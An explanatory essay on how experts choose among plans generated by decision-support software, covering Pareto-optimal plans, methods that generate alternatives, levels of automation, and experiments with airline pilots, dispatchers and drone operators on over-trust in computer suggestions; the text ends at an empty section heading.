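# How experts choose among plans generated by a computer

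## What it means to choose among computed plans

A decision-support system is a computer program that helps a person make a decision. Many compute plans, such as paths for a surgeon to guide an electrode into the brain, arrangements of radiation beams for a tumour, routes for an airliner, timetables for a city's schools, or courses of action for a military staff. The program often produces several candidates, and an expert accepts one, alters one or rejects them all. The candidates that the system shows the expert form the *option set*.

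The program searches for plans and the expert selects one. Search suits a machine because there are far too many possible plans for anyone to check by hand, while each check (how long is this path, how much fuel does this route burn) is plain arithmetic. The program could also make the selection if an expert could say exactly what makes one plan better than another. Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues (2023), in *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?*, a survey of tools for such decisions, doubt that experts can do this in complex problems, even approximately. They cite research suggesting that people often work out their preferences as they choose, and that the context affects the result. If so, a program that needs those preferences first to return one best plan would often need them before they exist.

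Osika and colleagues also found few systematic studies of who the decision-makers are or what support they need to select a plan. Much of the research they reviewed was based on the researchers' own assumptions.

### Five invented paths

An *objective* is a quantity that a good plan makes large or small, such as fuel used or distance from a blood vessel. The best plan for a single objective is the one that scores best on it. Two or more objectives usually conflict, so choosing among plans requires a weaker standard than "best".

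One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The other plan is then a *dominated plan*. A *Pareto-optimal plan*, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is one that no other available plan dominates, so switching to another plan can improve one objective only by worsening another. The *Pareto front* is the set of objective values of all the Pareto-optimal plans for a problem. A *weighted sum* combines the objectives into a single score by multiplying each one by a weight and adding the results.

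Suppose a program has found five paths for an electrode, and the surgeon cares only that the path is short and stays far from the nearest blood vessel. The distance to that vessel is the clearance. Each path's score is its length minus *w* times its clearance, and lower is better. The weight *w* is the number of millimetres of extra length the surgeon would accept for one more millimetre of clearance.

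| Path | Clearance (mm) | Length (mm) | Score, *w* = 1 | Score, *w* = 5 | Score, *w* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 80 | 74 | 50 | 26 |
| B | 5 | 74 | 69 | 49 | 29 |
| C | 4 | 65 | 61 | 45 | 29 |
| D | 4 | 72 | 68 | 52 | 36 |
| E | 2 | 60 | 58 | 50 | 42 |

C dominates D because it has the same clearance and is 7 mm shorter. Among A, B, C and E, a plan with more clearance is always longer, so these four make up the Pareto front.

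E has the best score when *w* is below 2.5, C when *w* is between 2.5 and 7.5, and A when *w* is above 7.5. B never has the best score, because it beats C only when *w* is above 9 and beats A only when *w* is below 6. On a graph of length against clearance, a straight line from C to A passes through 72.5 mm at a clearance of 5 mm. B, at 74 mm, lies 1.5 mm above that line, so no value of *w* gives it the best score. But B is still the right choice for a surgeon who insists on 5 mm of clearance and otherwise wants the shortest path.

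Specialists call a plan like B "unsupported", and the mathematics behind it is old and settled. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) restates that the plan with the best weighted sum is always Pareto-optimal if every weight is positive. The converse, that every Pareto-optimal plan has the best weighted sum for some set of weights, requires convexity, meaning that the front has no dents. In many applications the front has dents, and no combination of weights will find the plans inside them. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), a textbook, describes the extreme case of a front that is a single dent from end to end, where a weighted sum returns only the two ends. An expert who saw only those two plans would conclude that no compromise existed.

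A weighted sum is also "fully compensatory," as *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) puts it, meaning that enough gain on one objective can make up for any loss on another. With *w* = 1, path E scores best even though it passes 2 mm from a vessel, because it is 5 mm shorter than C and has only 2 mm less clearance. A surgeon may think no saving in length justifies going that close, and a weight is a poor way to express such a limit. Even people willing to supply weights have trouble interpreting them, because a weight's effect depends on the scales and units of the objectives, as Ceyhan (2026) observes in *ParetoChat*.

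### Four ways to build an option set

The most direct approach is to *sample the Pareto front*, which means computing many Pareto-optimal plans and then showing all of them or a spread. Some programs do this by running a weighted sum repeatedly with different weights. In the example, eleven runs with *w* set to each whole number from 0 to 10 return E three times, C five times and A three times, so B is still missing. *Multi-Objective Recommendations* (2021), a tutorial, warns that evenly spaced weights may not produce evenly spaced plans.

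Other scores avoid the trap, including a family that judges each plan by its worst shortfall from a target. If the target is 6 mm of clearance and 70 mm of length, and each missing millimetre of clearance counts as 5 mm of length, then the worst shortfall is 10 for A (too long), 10 for C (too close to the vessel) and 20 for E. B misses by 5 on clearance and 4 on length, so its worst shortfall is 5 and it scores best. Ceyhan notes that suitable functions of this kind can reach every Pareto-optimal plan, provided that the program solves each problem exactly. The number of plans is still a difficulty. According to Osika and colleagues, a problem with five objectives can yield hundreds of plans, and people can find the trade-offs overwhelming with as few as three or four objectives. Many plans may also be near-copies of one another. In radiotherapy the software can even blend neighbouring plans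 into new ones, which electrode paths do not allow.

*Ranking by one score* takes less computation. The program scores every plan it has found and shows the top few in order. With *w* = 1, a list of three would contain E, C and D, which includes a dominated plan and leaves out both of the paths with the most clearance. With *w* = 5, the list begins with C and B, so a ranked list can include a plan that the score would never put first. How much such a list helps depends on how much its entries differ. In a real problem, shifting an entry point by a millimetre may barely change the score, so the top ten can be ten versions of one idea. Chang, Brill and Hopkins (1981), in *Methods for Generating Alternative Solutions to Water Resources Planning Problems*, criticize an earlier method for planning sewage works because it tended to produce too many plans, most of them much alike.

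A person can also build the set one plan at a time, by *re-solving under changed constraints*. The surgeon looks at C, decides that 4 mm is too little, and asks for the shortest path with at least 5 mm of clearance. The program returns B. Such methods go back to the early 1970s, and Ceyhan describes several. In STEM, the person looks at a compromise plan and names an objective that may get somewhat worse, and the program searches again within the narrower region that remains. In NIMBUS, the person marks each objective as one to improve, improve up to a stated level, hold, let worsen or let move freely.

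Ceyhan's own system uses a language model to turn requests in ordinary English into settings for the solver. The model made translation errors in a trial on past courier assignments at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, so Ceyhan argues that users should be able to see and correct the settings. Interactive methods spare people from reviewing hundreds of plans, but they show only the plans that a person's requests happen to bring up. For example, a surgeon who doesn't think to ask for 5 mm will never see B.

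All of this holds only if the objectives in the program are the ones that matter. E. Downey Brill, an engineer who worked on water systems, argued in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* (1979) that planning models leave important things out, so the best real plan may be among the dominated ones. Path D, for example, might enter the skull through an opening from an earlier operation that isn't in the program's data. Many surgeons might accept 7 mm of extra length to use that opening, but a program that discards dominated plans would have deleted D before anyone saw it.

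Brill, Chang and Hopkins concluded in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (1982) that the program should search for a small number of plans that are all near-optimal on the modelled objectives but differ greatly from one another in the actions they require. The paper's title became the name of a tradition, and its method is called Hop, Skip and Jump.

1. Find the cheapest plan. Call its cost *c\**.
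2. Decide how much extra cost, *a*, is tolerable. This sets a ceiling of *c\** + *a*.
3. Search again under the original requirements and the ceiling, but stop minimising cost. Minimise instead the total size of everything that the cheapest plan used. This pushes the result towards components that the cheapest plan left idle.
4. Repeat, each time minimising everything that any earlier plan used, until there are enough different plans or no new ones appear.

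Chang and colleagues tried the method on a hypothetical regional sewage system with 15 sources of wastewater, 12 candidate sites for treatment plants and 15 possible interceptors, the large sewers that carry flow between sites. The cheapest plan cost $1.917 million a year and used six treatment plants and nine interceptors. They then allowed alternatives to cost up to 10% more. The second plan cost $2.076 million, about 8% above the minimum, and used nine treatment plants and seven interceptors. The two plans shared only four treatment plants, which the constraints required in every solution. The second plan is worse on cost, but a town that objects to one of the first plan's sewer routes might prefer it.

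Engineers who plan energy systems have since taken up the idea. *An Optimal Solution is Not Enough* (Viens, Skolfield and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy problem in which the best plan scores 100 on the main objective and 1 on a secondary one, while another plan scores 99 and 100. Giving up 1% on the main objective therefore raises the secondary score a hundredfold. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness* (2025), which covers power networks, adds that the cost difference between near-optimal plans may be much smaller than the uncertainty in the cost figures, in which case calling one of them "the optimum" means little. Commercial solvers such as Gurobi and CPLEX can now return a pool of solutions.

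Later studies have not always kept the number of plans small. In *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) generated 691 energy plans for the campus of Ruhr University Bochum. Because people find such large sets hard to interpret, they interviewed eleven stakeholders and evaluated all 691 plans by each one's stated preferences. This brings back ranking but keeps disagreements between stakeholders visible. Even a large set may not cover the full range of near-optimal plans. *ORACLE* (2025) compares a new search method with existing ones on a model of the Swiss energy system and finds that the existing ones miss significant areas of the near-optimal space.

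Some direct evidence about the people who choose comes from experiments in *MGA* (Brill, Flach and colleagues, 1990), which support the view that a person and a machine together do better with a few dissimilar alternatives than with a set of similar ones.

### Where option sets sit on the scale of automation

However the program builds its set of plans, someone has to decide how much of it to show. The usual scale for this has ten levels and comes from Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) report on the remote control of underwater vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. At level 1, in the wording that later writers commonly use, the computer gives no help and the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a complete set of alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person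 approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. Above that the person can only receive a report afterwards, and at level 10 the person has no part at all.

The computer offers a set of options at levels 2 and 3, and a single option at level 4. The search can be the same at all three levels. With *w* = 1, the surgeon sees five paths at level 2, paths E, C and D at level 3, and only path E at level 4. At each higher level, the rule that narrows the options does more of the selecting, and the surgeon may never learn which paths it removed.

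Shneiderman (2020) objects that the levels-of-automation scale places human control and computer control at opposite ends of a line, when a good design can have a great deal of both. Jamieson and Skraaning go further and question whether such scales predict anything or help designers at all. An experiment reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* lends some support to these criticisms. People did worse when they generated options jointly with the machine than when either did so alone, whereas automating the selection lowered their workload and raised their awareness of the situation. A single level cannot capture that difference because it merges who generates the options with who picks one. The scale still works as a label for what is on the screen, but it looks weak as a theory of how the screen affects people. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens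 (2000) themselves insist, in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it.

### How the arrangement fails

*Over-trust* means accepting a machine's proposal that the person had the knowledge or data to reject. Much of the literature calls it automation bias. If a surgeon takes path C through a vessel that is missing from the program's map, that is over-trust if the scan on the surgeon's desk shows the vessel, but not if no scan showed it. The result is just as bad for the patient in both cases.

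*Under-use*, the reverse, is rejecting a machine's proposal that is at least as good as what replaces it. A surgeon who dismisses B and draws a path by hand that has the same clearance but is 3 mm longer has under-used the program. This failure is the harder one to notice because a plan that nobody carries out produces no bad result.

*Reduced understanding*, which researchers also call the out-of-the-loop problem, is a weaker grasp of the situation and the plan because a machine did the planning. It can occur even when the choice is a good one. The surgeon who chose C from a list may know less about what lies beside it than one who spent half an hour drawing it, which matters when something forces a change during the operation.

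*Brittleness* is a planning program's failure in situations its designers did not model, such as when brain tissue has shifted since the scan. Brill's argument concerns a related problem, in which the program works as designed but the design omits some objectives. Brittleness is the main reason for having an expert at the end of the process, and both over-trust and reduced understanding make that expert a less effective safeguard.

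### Judging a choice when no single answer is right

If one surgeon picks plan A and another picks plan E, both may be choosing well, given what each cares about. Researchers who want to say that people chose badly therefore need a standard that does not depend on knowing the right answer. Ceyhan supplies one with a simulation in which a language model plays the decision-maker and a hidden formula gives the true value of each plan. This is a fair way to test software, but it does not carry over to people, because it relies on a formula that exists before the session starts, and Osika and colleagues doubt that real decision-makers have one.

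The cleanest test of people's choices is to count how often they pick a dominated plan. Anyone who cares only about clearance and length but picks D over C has made a mistake, whatever weight they put on each. But a surgeon may be right to pick D for a reason outside the model, so the test is conclusive in a laboratory task where nothing else matters but only suggestive in a hospital. It yields no data if the program removes dominated plans beforehand.

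Researchers can measure over-trust directly by giving people a plan with a known fault and counting how many accept it, provided that the participants were able to spot the fault. A fair experiment also includes good plans and counts how many are wrongly rejected, because otherwise a person who rejects everything would get a perfect score. Faults tend to be much more common in experiments than in daily work, so participants may stay more alert than they would after a year of sound plans.

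Agreement between experts is easy to measure but hard to interpret. If ten surgeons independently choose plan B, that is some evidence for B, but they may share a habit from the same training. If they split between A and C, they may simply weigh path length differently. Two people choosing at random will agree half the time when there are two paths and one time in five when there are five, so raw agreement rates are not comparable when the number of options differs. A program's agreement with experts should also be compared with the experts' agreement with one another. Matching a given surgeon 60% of the time may seem poor for a program, but less so if other surgeons match that surgeon no more often.

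People care most about later outcomes, such as whether the patient bled or the flight landed with fuel to spare. But these outcomes arrive late and depend on much besides the choice, and nobody observes what would have happened under the plans the expert rejected. Serious harm is also rare in most of these fields, so studies must be very large. If one way of choosing paths led to bleeding in 2% of operations and another in 1% (again, invented figures), a trial would need roughly 2,300 patients in each group to detect the difference at the usual statistical standards.

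## Airline pilots and a computer that proposes routes

When a storm blocks an airliner's path, the flight crew, the airline's dispatchers and air traffic controllers all help find another route. They want one that avoids storms and rough air, burns little fuel and arrives on time. In the early 1990s, researchers at Ohio State University and elsewhere built an experimental route-planning program, the Flight-Planning Test Bed, and had airline pilots use it. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) studied how computer-generated routes change which alternatives a planner explores and how the planner judges them. The computer proposed a bad route in one of the four scenarios, so the experiment was also an early test of whether pilots trust such a program too much.

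### Three versions of one program

Each pilot had two screens. One showed a map of the United States with the weather, either current or forecast for an hour ahead, and up to four possible routes. The other listed the legs of a route with their altitudes and turbulence, and compared the routes on arrival time, remaining fuel and distance. The three versions of the program differed in where the routes came from.

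The *sketching* group drew every route by hand. A pilot clicked on a series of navigational fixes, which are named points on the map, and the computer filled in altitudes, times and fuel. The *request* group could also sketch, or could set a destination and the maximum acceptable turbulence and precipitation and have the computer find the shortest route within those limits. The *automatic* group had both tools, and each scenario opened with a suggested route already on the map, which the computer had generated using default limits of no turbulence and no precipitation. These pilots were told that they could accept the suggestion, keep the original route or develop their own.

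The program's one serious weakness, which the researchers knew about, was that it treated the forecast as certain. It counted a route just outside a predicted storm as clear, however unreliable the prediction was.

Thirty male pilots from eight major airlines volunteered. They averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The researchers assigned ten at random to each version. Each session lasted three hours, about half of it training, and every pilot worked through the same four flights in the same order.

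| Flight | What the pilots did | Sketching (of 10) | Request (of 10) | Automatic (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Portland to Northbrook | Took the computer's northern route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| | Worked out routes on both sides of the storm | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Oakland to Joliet | Passed up the faster northern side | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| | Worked out routes on both sides | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | Took the computer's poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
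| | Worked out more than one kind of route | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | Took a northern route like the computer's | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| | Worked out more than one kind of route | 6 | 5 | 9 |

### Drawing a route made pilots doubt the forecast

On the Portland flight, a solid line of thunderstorms blocked the planned route. All 30 pilots went north of it, but they disagreed about how far. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 18 took the one it offered, which turned back towards the destination fairly close to the storm. Only two of the ten sketchers chose that path, and six stayed farther north. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives a two-sided probability of about 0.005 for 2 out of 10 against 9 out of 10.

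Layton and colleagues had asked the pilots to think aloud, and they traced the difference to one point on the map. A pilot sketching a northern route eventually reached a fix labelled DPR, where he could continue east or turn south towards the destination. He zoomed in to see the next fix, and the enlarged map showed that the southern turn passed close to the forecast storm. It was then natural to ask what would happen if the storm moved, and one sketcher wondered aloud what he would face if "the system moved further north and the thunderstorms started to pop up". Most of the sketchers then continued east.

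The pilots in the automatic group, who were given a finished route, did not have to make that choice. They looked at the whole route on the national map, and only five of the ten displayed the jet routes, compared with all ten sketchers. They saw that the route cleared the storm and that its fuel figure was better than the original plan's, and they accepted it. One pilot checked the arrival time and the fuel and then selected the route, with no sign that he had considered a different storm track.

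The researchers call both routes reasonable, but the program could not have recommended the cautious one because it treated the forecast as certain. If the forecast is certain, flying farther north adds distance with no benefit, so the cautious route is a dominated plan. Its advantage is the margin it leaves if the forecast is wrong, which the program did not account for. Brill's criticism of planning models that omit objectives applies here.

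The researchers hadn't predicted the result for this flight either. They had expected that automatic suggestions might make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but they did not notice that this applied to the Portland scenario when they prepared it. They admit that as designers they had behaved much like the pilots in the automatic group.

I would not conclude from this that drawing by hand is what makes people careful.

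The sketching version changed two things at once, because pilots had to both build the route and look at it up close. The same doubt might arise if a program proposed a finished route and then enlarged the map where the route passes nearest the storm, but the experiment didn't test this.

The pilots who sketched routes by hand did worse on the Oakland flight. A line of storms again lay across the route, and the southern end looked like the smaller obstacle, but the winds were tailwinds to the north and headwinds to the south. Four of the ten sketchers went south, on routes that used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Nine of the request group and all ten of the automatic group went north. Three sketchers never opened the wind display, so they never learned of the headwinds.

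The request group knew even less about the wind. Only three of its ten pilots displayed the wind, yet nine ended up on the better side of the storm, presumably because the computer's route went that way. So a good choice is weak evidence that the person understood the situation.

The statistics are also weaker here than for the Portland flight. Layton and colleagues report a chi-square test with a probability just under 0.044, but that test is unreliable when the expected counts are this small. An exact test on the same three-way split gives about 0.09. The direction of the result makes sense, because search programs are designed to find an efficient route among a great many, but with only ten pilots per group, the difference could be due to chance.

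### Rejecting the better route and keeping the suggestion

The San Antonio flight was the one for which the computer proposed a bad route. The researchers chose it for that reason and built it from real weather data. Thunderstorms were scattered over a large area, with tops between 28,000 and 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb no higher than 33,000. Two routes were plausible. The eastern route passed between two severe storms that could grow and merge, and ran extremely close to the forecast position of an intense storm. The western route had moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight.

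The computer returned the eastern route when the limits were set to no turbulence and no precipitation, and the western route when a pilot allowed light amounts of both. The automatic group saw the eastern route first because the strict limits were the default. The program searched correctly, but it was brittle in a way that an experiment can measure, because its designers had given it no way to reason about a forecast that might be wrong.

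Four pilots in the automatic group took the eastern route, as did three in the request group and one sketcher. The records don't support the idea that the four trusted the computer and stopped thinking. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out more than one kind of route on this flight, more than in either other group, and all 30 pilots looked at the radar.

One pilot's session shows how the error came about. He compared the suggested eastern route with the original one before opening any weather display. He then looked at the weather and sketched a western route of his own, but rejected it when he found a forecast of moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet for the last third of the flight. He had no other candidate, so he took the computer's route. In the debriefing he said he preferred the western one.

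Several pilots in the automatic group rejected the western route because of its turbulence. Psychologists call this *elimination by aspects*, a strategy Amos Tversky described in 1972, in which a person drops an option as soon as it fails on one criterion instead of weighing it as a whole. The pilots then accepted the eastern route by default, without considering what the storms on either side of it might do.

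The suggestion also had an advantage that the pilots may not have noticed. They judged the western route on turbulence, and the computer had designed the eastern route to have none. If a pilot compares another route with the program's on the criterion the program used, the program's route will nearly always score better. The real problem with the eastern route was the uncertainty of the forecast, which the screen didn't show.

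These choices still fit the definition of over-trust, since the pilots had the data to reject the route. But Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow a label to guide a designer, and the San Antonio flight supports their view. These pilots did check the computer's work, so telling them to check it would have achieved little.

The sketcher who chose the eastern route did so without any suggestion. He planned from fix to fix, each time preferring the next leg that looked farther from a storm, and never compared the whole eastern route with a western one. He also used the forecast map to plan the first part of the flight, when he needed the current one, which showed no storms in the area he was avoiding. He too said afterwards that the western route was clearly better. Planning leg by leg had made sketchers cautious near Portland, but it led this one to a worse route. Two other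 sketchers struggled to settle on a route, making six attempts each, and another went east around the entire storm system, using 24% more fuel than the western route needed.

The researchers judged the eastern route "poor". The task ended when the pilots chose a route, so no flight showed whether the gap between the storms stayed open. Still, the researchers' reasons are good, and the two debriefings support their judgement because those pilots condemned their own choices.

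### A flight with no right answer

On the New Orleans flight, the computer proposed passing north of an isolated storm near Dallas. This was the shortest route, but it broke pilots' rule of thumb to pass upwind of a thunderstorm, since the storm was drifting slowly north-east. Going south used 368 pounds (167 kg) more fuel, about 2%, and took three minutes longer. Neither route dominates the other if safety margin counts as an objective.

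Seventeen pilots went north, ten went south and three kept to the original path. Seven of the ten pilots in the automatic group went north, as the computer proposed, compared with five in each of the other groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One pilot in the request group asked the computer twice, with different limits, and got a northern route both times. He then considered how far he could trust the forecast and went south to be sure of missing the storm. Layton and colleagues see such differences as a reason to let people build their own routes even when the computer offers one. It is impossible to tell from the data whether the pilots disagreed about the weather or about how much safety is worth.

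### What ten pilots per group can establish

The San Antonio result is the best known part of the study, but statistically it is among the weakest. The abstract of *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report by Smith, McCoy and colleagues on the same 30 pilots, includes the claim that one of the designs "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". The comparison is four pilots against one. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided probability of about 0.30 for that difference, so a gap this large would turn up often even if the suggestion had no effect. Given that one sketcher chose the eastern route, seven pilots in the automatic group would have had to choose it for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. Reliably detecting a true difference between 10% and 40% would take somewhat more than 30 pilots in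 each group.

The 1994 paper ends by stressing that a design could induce 40% of pilots to select a poor plan. However, 10% of the sketchers selected that plan without prompting, so on these figures the suggestion can account for at most 30 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from slightly below zero to about 60.

The flights also came in a fixed order, so the computer had already given the automatic group two good routes by the time they reached the San Antonio flight. Pilots who met the bad suggestion first might have been more suspicious of it. Only one flight had a bad suggestion, so any peculiarity of its weather map could have affected the result. A single afternoon also cannot show how years of using ready-made routes would affect a pilot's skill.

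The evidence about process is better. The Portland choices differ by far more than chance would produce, the think-aloud records show why, and the groups explored different amounts on the San Antonio flight (reported p < 0.022). The way a computer offers a route probably changes what pilots examine, but it is unknown how many additional bad choices this causes.

### The same flights with dispatchers

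Pilots might not be the fairest test, because planning routes is an airline dispatcher's job. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993) reports an identical experiment with 27 dispatchers. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) covers 27 dispatchers and 30 pilots together. These numbers match the two earlier studies, so it looks like a joint analysis of them, not a new replication. If the 57 people were evenly divided, 19 used each version, up from ten in the study of pilots but still too few to reliably detect a difference between 10% and 40%.

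The 1997 paper starts from the standard answer to brittleness, which is to keep a person "in the loop" as a safeguard. It concludes that how well this works depends on the role the computer plays. A suggestion that arrives while people are still working out the problem themselves can influence both how they read the situation and how they evaluate the alternatives. The effect on how they read the situation is more worrying, because a misreading of the weather carries into every comparison of plans, whereas a mistake in judging one plan can still be corrected by comparing it with another.

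The pilots' results fit that conclusion but do not prove that timing is the cause. The automatic version gave its suggestion earlier than the request version, but it also did so unasked and used limits that the pilot had not set. On the San Antonio flight, the two groups differed by one pilot. Zhang studied how people work for a doctoral thesis on AI-driven decision support and similarly concludes that a recommendation can help but should come towards the end of the decision process.

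### A computer that comments on the person's plan

One option is to let the person plan first and have the computer respond afterward. A *critiquing system* takes a problem and a person's partial or finished answer, and returns comments on the answer. It can be useful even when it lacks the information to solve the whole problem, so it suits fields where nobody can write down everything relevant.

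Guerlain, Smith and colleagues tested the idea in blood banks in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (1995). Before a transfusion, a laboratory may need to identify antibodies in the patient's blood that would react with the donor's cells, and the reasoning is easy to get wrong. The researchers compared medical technologists who used a critiquing program with others who had no decision support. Across four cases, the group with the program misdiagnosed significantly less often (p < 0.000005).

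That is much firmer evidence than anything in the flight-planning results, but it supports critiquing only over working alone, because the comparison group had no help. The experiment did not compare critiquing with a program that proposes answers.

Critiquing would not have fixed the weakness behind the San Antonio suggestion either. A critiquing program that treated the same forecast as certain would have found no fault with the eastern route, and might have flagged the cautious routes sketched near Portland as a waste of fuel. The sketcher who drew the eastern route himself could even have taken the lack of criticism as approval. Critiquing does give some protection to the pilot's own reading of the weather, because the pilot has to study the storm before the computer contributes anything. This takes time, and a dispatcher, who may be following ten or twenty flights at once, cannot draw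 a new route by hand for each.

Layton and colleagues suggested a compromise in which the computer would still search for routes. It would find the best route of each kind, say one north of the storm and one south, and the pilot would choose between them. To choose, the pilot would have to compare the two, which might raise the same question about the forecast that sketching had. The idea resembles Brill's proposal to offer a few very different plans. The researchers also suggested an alert for any route that runs too near a developing storm, or having the program withhold such routes. They had not tested any of these ideas, and they warned that people might fixate on the computer's routes and miss a better one, or fail to notice that all the routes offered were poor.

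An interview in Aviation Week's *From Reactive to Predictive* describes commercial tools that now use machine learning on live and historical data to recommend several options to a dispatcher. However, if the software computes all the options from a single forecast, an error in that forecast can spoil them all.

During a trial of Flyways, a program that proposes fuel-saving routes, dispatchers at Alaska Airlines accepted its alternative only about a third of the time, according to Fortune (2021). One reason was that the program might send an aircraft towards what looked like a dangerous storm because it predicted that the storm would be gone by the time the aircraft arrived. Unlike the pilots who took the eastern route to San Antonio, these dispatchers doubted the forecast, and they had a legal duty to make the final decision. Some of their refusals may have been under-use, with fuel burned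 to avoid a storm that had already cleared. The acceptance rate doesn't show how many refusals were of this kind and how many kept an aircraft out of danger.

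## One suggestion, a short list or every option

Layton and colleagues suggested offering pilots the best route of each kind, but they did not test how many routes to show. Researchers have since varied the number of options in other tasks. A longer list is more likely to contain the best plan, but it also gives the person more chances to pick a worse one. *Choice, Uncertainty, and Decision Superiority* (Ward, 2023) reviews the research on this trade-off. More choice makes people more confident in their decisions, but it can also make deciding harder and less satisfying and lead to worse results. Familiarity reduces these harms, while effort and complexity increase them. These harms are a concern for planning software because its users face complex decisions and military versions can produce thousands of options.

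### Listed times picked

If one plan is the best and success means choosing it, the chance of success is the chance that the best plan is on the list multiplied by the chance that the person picks it when it is listed. The figures below are invented.

| Plans shown | Best plan is listed | Person picks it if listed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.855 |
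| 10 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.743 |

Showing three plans works best here, but a single suggestion would be better if the machine were slightly more accurate. People who pick correctly from three plans 90% of the time can't succeed more often than that, however good the list is, so a single suggestion is better once the machine's first choice is right more than 90% of the time. The list of ten adds four percentage points of coverage over the list of three, so it would do better than the shorter list only if people picked correctly from it more than 86% of the time.

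The middle row can be split by the best plan's rank. Out of 100 cases, the best plan comes first in 80 and second or third in 15. Suppose people choose it 95% of the time when it comes first, which gives 76 successes. To reach 85.5, they must also choose it in 9.5 of the other 15 cases. Compared with a single suggestion, the list therefore adds 9.5 successes and loses 4. A person who always takes the first plan succeeds in 80 cases, the same as with one suggestion.

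The 1.00 in the top row is a high estimate because it assumes that people accept every suggestion. If an expert refuses one good suggestion in ten and replaces it with something worse, the success rate falls to 0.72. It rises above 0.80 if the expert spots the bad suggestions and finds the best plan unaided. The formula also counts the second-best plan as a complete failure, which is too harsh when the top few plans are nearly equal. It has no meaning when experts legitimately want different things. It suits tasks with a right answer, which most of the experiments on list length use.

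### The pull of the first-ranked option

*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes an experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) that compared three ways of presenting a machine's advice in a simulated command post. Participants looked at a map of enemy and friendly units, identified the most dangerous enemy and chose a friendly unit to engage it. The program showed them every possible pairing in order of priority, only the top three, or only the best one. A fourth version listed possible pairings with facts such as the distance between the units, but did not rate them. The advice was correct either 80% or 60% of the time.

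Correct advice made people more accurate, and it helped more when the ranked versions showed fewer options. Reliable recommendations also significantly shortened decision times, which matters to an army trying to fire first. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three ranked versions, but not with the plain list of facts. It fell further with the program that was right 80% of the time than with the one that was right 60% of the time. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo call this a paradox of automation, in which people look out for errors less as errors become rarer.

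Showing people the full ranked list did not protect them from a bad first entry. The list contained every pairing, including the right one, even when the ranking was wrong. In the terms of the invented table, the chance that the best option was listed was 1.00, so all of the loss came from how people picked.

I think the order of the list explains most of this, but the experiment can't prove it. Unlike the ranked versions, the plain one gave no ratings and left the raw data in view. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo mention both differences as possible reasons for its advantage. A cleaner test would give everyone the same facts about the same options and shuffle the order.

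They conclude that designers should automate risky decisions only to a moderate level. These results support that advice poorly, because the moderate version here, the top three, failed along with the other two. The results better support showing people the facts without a ranking, at least until the ranking is almost always right. An earlier air-defence experiment by Crocoll and Coury (1990) also supports this, because imperfect recommendations did more damage than imperfect information about a target. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) write more generally that the risk of adverse effects rises with the amount of support that automation gives.

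Order matters for the electrode paths too, because the weight determines which path is listed first. If surgeons tend to choose paths near the top of the list, whoever set the weight has partly decided which path they choose.

### Taking options away

A program can also narrow the choice by blocking actions without ranking them. Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Give Me a Choice* with 274 online participants, who oversaw a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos. Towards the end of each, the drone ran into trouble, such as strong wind, a failing battery or an obstacle, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose an action. The screen always displayed six actions, including flying higher and landing immediately. Some participants could choose any of the six, while for others a simulated AI had greyed out all but four, two or one.

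People with only one open action saved the drone more often than any other group, and decided faster. They could hardly fail, because the open action was always the right one in the nine rounds that counted. In the tenth round, which the researchers left out of the accuracy scores, no action could save the drone in any version. The study therefore cannot show what happens when the AI removes the right action. A person with one open action can't be more accurate than the AI that chose it, so if the AI had been right 60% of the time, this group could have saved at most 60% of its drones.

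Cutting six actions to four or two did not produce a statistically significant gain in accuracy overall. This may be because Faas and colleagues kept the wrong actions that people had picked most often in an earlier study, so the AI mostly removed mistakes that few people would have made anyway. The paper's statistical models imply that, on the first decision, people with two actions were right about 48% of the time and people with six about 33%. Guessing would have given 50% and 17%, so people with two actions did no better than chance. Most of the accuracy gap between these two groups had closed by the ninth decision.

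The people with only one available action felt less autonomous than every other group. They also rated the work as less meaningful than people with two or six actions did, and both gaps widened during the session, which typically lasted 40 minutes. But they found the task less demanding than people with four or six actions did, and they reported having as much fun as the other groups. Most of the loss of autonomy occurred between two actions and one, so a choice of just two preserved much of people's sense of control.

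Among people who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous were also more accurate, by about five percentage points for each step on a seven-point scale. Participants learned after every decision whether they had saved the drone, and people who keep succeeding may well feel more in control, so this correlation doesn't show that autonomy improves decisions.

### Tuning the number of options

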